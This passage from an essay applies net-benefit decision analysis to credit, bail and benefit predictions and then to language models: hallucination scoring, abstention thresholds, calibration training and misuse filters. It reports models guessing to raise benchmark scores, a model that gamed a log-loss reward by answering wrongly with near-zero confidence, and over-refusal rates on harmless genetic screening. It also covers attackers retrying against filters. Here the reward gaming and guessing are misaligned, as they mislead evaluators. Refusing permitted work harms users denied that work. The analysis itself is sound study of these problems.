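The model helps every group, and it helps the worst-off group most. Leaving ethnicity out of the predictors made the model underestimate the risk of Asian people and cut their gain by 32, to 23. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between white and Asian people, but only by making both worse off, so fairness shouldn't be judged by the size of the gap alone. The gains are calculated, not observed, on the assumption that the programme works equally well for everyone in a sample that was 94% white.

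These fairness results don't carry over to bail, where flagged defendants go to jail. Flagged patients get help, so a group with more flagged members receives more of the benefit. A group with more flagged defendants bears more of the harm, and whether it also receives the benefit depends on who the victims would have been.

### When people adapt

Fraudsters study what triggers an investigation and change their behaviour, so a decision curve drawn from last year's cases may describe a model that no longer works.

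Chi and Birbil's scorecard illustrates the incentive. A borrower under 52 with no late payments, no property loan and few credit lines who uses their full credit limit scores 10 points, which gives a predicted risk of 14.0%. If the borrower moves a tenth of the balance elsewhere for a week, the score drops to 9 and the predicted risk to 2.8%, although the total debt is the same. The 9 points for an earlier late payment are much harder to remove.

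The damage may be modest. If 100 such borrowers slipped into a low-risk band of 1,000 people, the band's default rate would rise from 2.8% to about 3.8%, still well below a 10% threshold. With the earlier prices, the lender would lose $240 on each of the 100 and still profit from the band as a whole. Adaptation can also help the lender, since a borrower who actually pays off debt becomes a better risk.

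Wang and colleagues give a more troubling example, a proposed score that would have allocated donor kidneys partly by how long each patient was likely to live after the transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to receive one, which would have weakened the incentive for people to look after their kidneys. Few people seem likely to neglect their health for this reason. The concern is much stronger where deception is easy and the reward is large, as in benefit fraud. An agency there would need to repeat its validation regularly on a random sample of recent cases.

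### What a stated threshold is still good for

Defenders of net benefit can reply that every yes-or-no policy already has a threshold, even if nobody has stated it. Wisconsin's education department set its cut-off at a graduation probability of 78.5% to get a suitable number of pupils into each category, without publicly weighing the harm of needless help against that of a missed dropout. Flores and colleagues point out that maximising accuracy in criminal sentencing treats a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release, which most legal and ethical traditions reject. Stating a threshold lets people dispute it. Stevenson and Mayson could show how far detention practice departs from its official justification only because they put a number on the threshold.

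A range of thresholds can also represent several parties. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 defendants. If the court released everyone, 10 of the flagged defendants and 18 of the other 900 would commit a violent offence.

| Threshold | Net benefit, detain nobody | Net benefit, detain the flagged | Net benefit, detain everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.005 | −0.023 |
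| 25% | 0 | −0.020 | −0.296 |

Someone would detain everybody at a 1% threshold and nobody at a 25% threshold. The tool is the best option only for people whose thresholds fall between 2% and 10%. Presenting the scores better in court would not reconcile people with such different thresholds, but they can see that the threshold is what they disagree about.

People with different thresholds sometimes support the same decision. The rearrest rate in the COMPAS study was 2.5%, so anyone with a higher threshold, whether 5% or 100%, should oppose a month's detention based on that score alone.

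When the parties do disagree, averaging over their thresholds doesn't resolve the disagreement. Flores and colleagues' restricted score averages regret over a range of thresholds, and if each threshold belongs to a different party, the weights in that average determine how much each party counts. Adding up everyone's harms and benefits, as in the welfare example, gives a single threshold, but it allows a large enough gain for some people to justify any loss to others. Many people reject that trade-off when liberty is at stake. If someone believes the state may never jail people for what they might do, no predicted risk can reach their threshold, so a decision curve can't help them decide.

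## Can net benefit be applied to language models and their safeguards?

A chatbot can respond to a factual question with an answer or with "I don't know". The company that runs it can let a request through or block it as likely misuse. Both are yes-or-no decisions in which one kind of error is worse than the other, so the arithmetic of net benefit applies to them too. Agreeing on a threshold is harder than for a biopsy.

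### Answering or abstaining

Language models often state falsehoods confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to how developers test the models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a mistake or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

They propose adding a rule to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it has an expected score of

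$$p-(1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p>t$. Averaged over $n$ questions, the score is

$$\frac{\text{right}}{n}-\frac{\text{wrong}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is the formula for net benefit. The event is that the model's answer is right, and acting means giving the answer. Always abstaining is the equivalent of acting on none and scores 0, while answering every question is the equivalent of acting on all. A threshold of 50% makes a mistake cost 1 point, and a threshold of 90% makes it cost 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

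Other versions of the rule rescale the same score. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives $t$ points for abstaining and none for a mistake. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the earlier version. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a mistake, which is net benefit multiplied by $1-t$. This is the scale of regret, so the choice between the regret and net benefit scales matters here too when a tester averages over several thresholds.

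In medicine, prevalence depends on the patients and is the same for every model, but a language model that knows more gets more answers right, so it can reach a higher net benefit. Net benefit then combines knowledge with judgement about when to answer, which suits a buyer, who cares about both, better than a researcher who wants to study abstention alone.

The threshold also doesn't come from harms. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect them, but think this is impractical because harms depend on the question, the application and the users. For example, a made-up load limit for a lift matters more than a made-up meaning for an acronym. They would accept an arbitrary or even random threshold as long as the question states it. A good score then means that a model can adjust to a stated threshold, but a pharmacy that wants to use the model still has to work out its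 own threshold.

### How penalties change the rankings

Kalai and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Several newer tests penalise mistakes. AA-Omniscience, by the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that look up documents before answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tests 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions under a range of penalties.

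| Test | Loss for a mistake | Implied threshold | What the model is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most benchmarks | 0 | 0% | Nothing |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 50% | That abstaining is better than a wrong answer |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 4 | 80% | Nothing about the scoring |
| Kalai and colleagues (2026) | 0, 1, 3 or 9 | 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% | The exact rule |
| *Honesty over Accuracy* | Up to 100 | Up to 99% | The exact rule |

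Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. Of the answers it gave, 46% were right, so it has a higher net benefit than a model that never answers only at thresholds below 46%. For o4-mini, the limit is 24%.

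The first AA-Omniscience results show the order of the models changing twice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports each model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which is its wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. The other columns follow from those figures and the published index.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net benefit, t = 50% | Net benefit, t = 75% |
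|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | −0.10 | −1.09 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 0.05 | −0.58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| No answers at all | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 is the most accurate of the three, Opus does best at a 50% threshold, and the small Haiku model does best at 75%. But at 75%, all three do worse than a model that never answers. Even at 50%, such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested. The models might have abstained more if the instructions had stated a 75% threshold.

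Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and about 87% of its answers were right. For someone with a threshold of 90%, its net benefit would still be about −0.29, which is worse than if it never answered.

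The lowest hallucination rate on that version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. At a 90% threshold, a model with that rate would have a higher net benefit than one that never answers if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. A low rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. On an earlier 2026 version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%.

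Kalai and colleagues worry that developers will ignore penalties for wrong answers if only specialist tests use them. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index, a mainstream ranking, has added AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers. It also dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

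Penalties can also change which techniques developers adopt. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both mistakes and accuracy, so the technique would score worse on accuracy alone. When the scoring rule was included in the question, the technique scored higher than the plain models at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

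### Do models follow a stated threshold?

All four models in that experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each of them scored below zero without the two-answer technique.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) looked more closely at why, using 12 versions of small open models and 1,000 short questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored between −1.08 and −0.23. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the extra abstentions don't appear to reflect caution. Without the line, a higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

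For up to 40% of the questions, a model's decisions across thresholds were inconsistent with any fixed confidence. For example, it might abstain at a 50% threshold and then answer at 90%. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

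These were small models, and the four larger ones did respond to the threshold, so the result may not carry over to current commercial systems. But it does show that an abstention rate alone can't establish that a model is weighing risks.

A developer can apply the threshold to a separate estimate of confidence instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. Moon did this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and recalibrating the probability it gave to "yes". Raising the threshold could then no longer increase the number of answers, and at 50% the method scored better than the one-line instruction. But when Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, it scored worse than that instruction at 75%.

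### Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was right 31% of the time but gave an average confidence of about 84%. If the model answered every question because its confidence was above a 75% threshold, its net benefit would be 0.31 − 0.69 × 3 = −1.76.

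Training can reduce this gap. The reward that worked best, a variant of log loss, cut the average calibration error from 0.53 to 0.06, while accuracy rose to 72%. Rewarding correct answers alone left the error at 0.46.

When the reward was plain log loss or the plain Brier score, accuracy fell below 1% and calibration error fell below 0.01. The model gave wrong answers and assigned them confidence near zero, which gets an almost perfect score. Log loss and the Brier score are proper for a forecaster who can't influence the event. But a language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts, so it can make its predictions easy by being reliably wrong. Net benefit doesn't reward this strategy, because answers that are never right can't score above zero.

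### Language models as clinical predictors

Some researchers use language models to estimate a patient's risk, and these estimates can be assessed with an ordinary decision curve. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested such models on data sets for sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia. The raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so the Brier scores were very poor. After recalibration, the scores were comparable to those of the best conventional models without recalibration.

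But the method of recalibration mattered. Platt calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, improved the Brier score but lowered the average net benefit for gastric cancer and leukaemia below the uncalibrated level. It squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow band, which left few thresholds that could separate one patient from another. Beta calibration, a more flexible method, gave the best results overall.

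*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive care specialists in predicting loss of blood supply to part of the brain in the days after a burst aneurysm. The model labeled fewer of the affected patients "low risk" than the doctors did, but it also used that label less often overall because it tended to overestimate risk. Its decision curve largely overlapped the doctors' at low to moderate thresholds, so its caution added little net benefit there. The investigators had no external data and regard the result as a hypothesis to test.

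*Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence Multimorbidity Score for Human–Machine Clinical Risk Stratification* reports a larger gain from using a language model to score the combined burden of a person's illnesses. In external cohorts, the score generally had the highest or nearly the highest net benefit at thresholds from 1% to 35%. Its average advantage over traditional indices was about 0.035 to 0.065, or 35 to 65 net true positives per 1,000 people. In a cohort of very old people, most of whom were at high risk of dying soon, the models barely differed. In another cohort, the net benefit was negative over part of the range.

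### A misuse filter with 99.9% accuracy

AI companies use filters to block requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. Its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 10,000 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,989,900 |

The filter's accuracy is 99.9%, and its AUC would be 0.9996 with the bell curves used earlier. But its PPV is only about 0.9%, and having no filter would be more accurate, at 99.999%. By the PPV condition, the filter is better than no filter only if stopping one misuse is worth more than avoiding about 105 wrongful refusals (10,000/95).

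The company's other default is to block every request, which amounts to withholding the model. That would stop five more misuses than the filter but cause 9,989,900 more refusals, so it is better only if stopping one misuse is worth more than about 2 million refusals. The filter beats both defaults if stopping one misuse is worth between 105 and 2 million refusals, so two people within that range can disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the harm of a misuse and still agree to use the filter.

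They would not agree on how strict the safeguard should be. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99 of the 100 malicious requests and blocks 1% of the benign ones. It stops four more misuses and causes 90,000 more refusals, or 22,500 for each additional misuse stopped.

| Value of stopping one misuse, in wrongful refusals | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 105 | No filter |
| 105 to 22,500 | The original filter |
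| 22,500 to 9.9 million | The stricter filter |
| More than 9.9 million | Withhold the model |

In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, chose to withhold new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on the company's safety measures, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons among the possible misuses. The filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

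In the invented example, it can make sense to pause release until the filters improve. With only the original filter, withholding the model is best for anyone who considers one misuse worse than 2 million refusals. The stricter filter raises that threshold to 9.9 million, so release becomes defensible even for people who consider a misuse extremely harmful. A more capable model strengthens the case for withholding, because each missed misuse can do more damage. A real pause also does less harm than the one in the example, since customers keep the older models and lose only the improvement while the pause lasts.

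### What developers publish about their filters

The example's 0.1% false positive rate is an average, and real rates depend heavily on the subject. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reported that its filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a harder, graduate-level test. Larger filters generally had lower rates without weaker defences, so current filters may do better.

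Suppose 1% of the 10 million requests are advanced chemistry questions, and the filter blocks 26% of them. That adds about 26,000 wrongful refusals. For the filter to break even, stopping one misuse must now be worth about 380 wrongful refusals, up from 105. Most of the harm would fall on chemists, who might reasonably switch to another product.

Models also refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused when asked to screen genetic sequences, some of which coded for toxins. The last column uses an assumed rate of one hazardous sequence in 1,000.

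| Model | Refused, toxin | Refused, harmless | Wrongful refusals per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% | 454 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | none |

It is unclear whether these refusals should count as true positives, because a model may decline when the subject is sensitive without having judged the sequence. *BioFirewall* calculates the results both with and without refusals counted as hazard warnings, and the true positive rate differs by a factor of about ten.

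### Rare catastrophes

The filter example assumed we know how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to stop one misuse. Doctors can at least estimate how many patients die when a cancer is missed. Nobody has comparable data for a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help.

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $1 and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. If one malicious request in a million leads to an attack, stopping one request is worth $10,000, and the company should use the original filter. If the chance is one in 100,000, stopping one is worth $100,000, and the stricter filter is better. If the chance is one in a billion, stopping one is worth $10, and the company should have no filter. A record of no attacks so far is consistent with all three probabilities, and with one in a billion it would be consistent even after several million malicious requests.

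The calculation also treats one loss of $10 billion as equal to 10 billion losses of $1. A company or government may reject that, because some disasters are irreversible and nobody can compensate the victims. It can instead limit the number of missed misuses and choose the filter with the fewest wrongful refusals within that limit. This method compares filters by sensitivity and specificity and avoids putting a dollar value on catastrophe, but setting the limit still requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

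### Unknown prevalence and persistent attackers

The break-even value also depends on how many requests are malicious. If 10 in 10 million were malicious, the original filter would cause about 1,050 wrongful refusals for each misuse it stopped. If 1,000 were, it would cause about 11. A company can review the requests its filter blocks, but the malicious requests it misses look like ordinary traffic. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in 100,000 is malicious, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random requests and find no malicious ones. They would also have to recognise malicious requests, which is difficult because a student and an attacker may ask the same chemistry question.

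People change their behaviour in response to a filter, as they do with credit scores and fraud checks, and attackers can also try again. If the filter caught each attempt independently 95% of the time, someone who made ten attempts would have a 40% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals, which raises that figure, and a company may close accounts after repeated refusals, which lowers it. Counting requests overstates what the filter achieves, because a blocked request counts as a true positive even if the attacker's next request succeeds. To count correctly, a company would have to treat each attacker, not each request, as one case.
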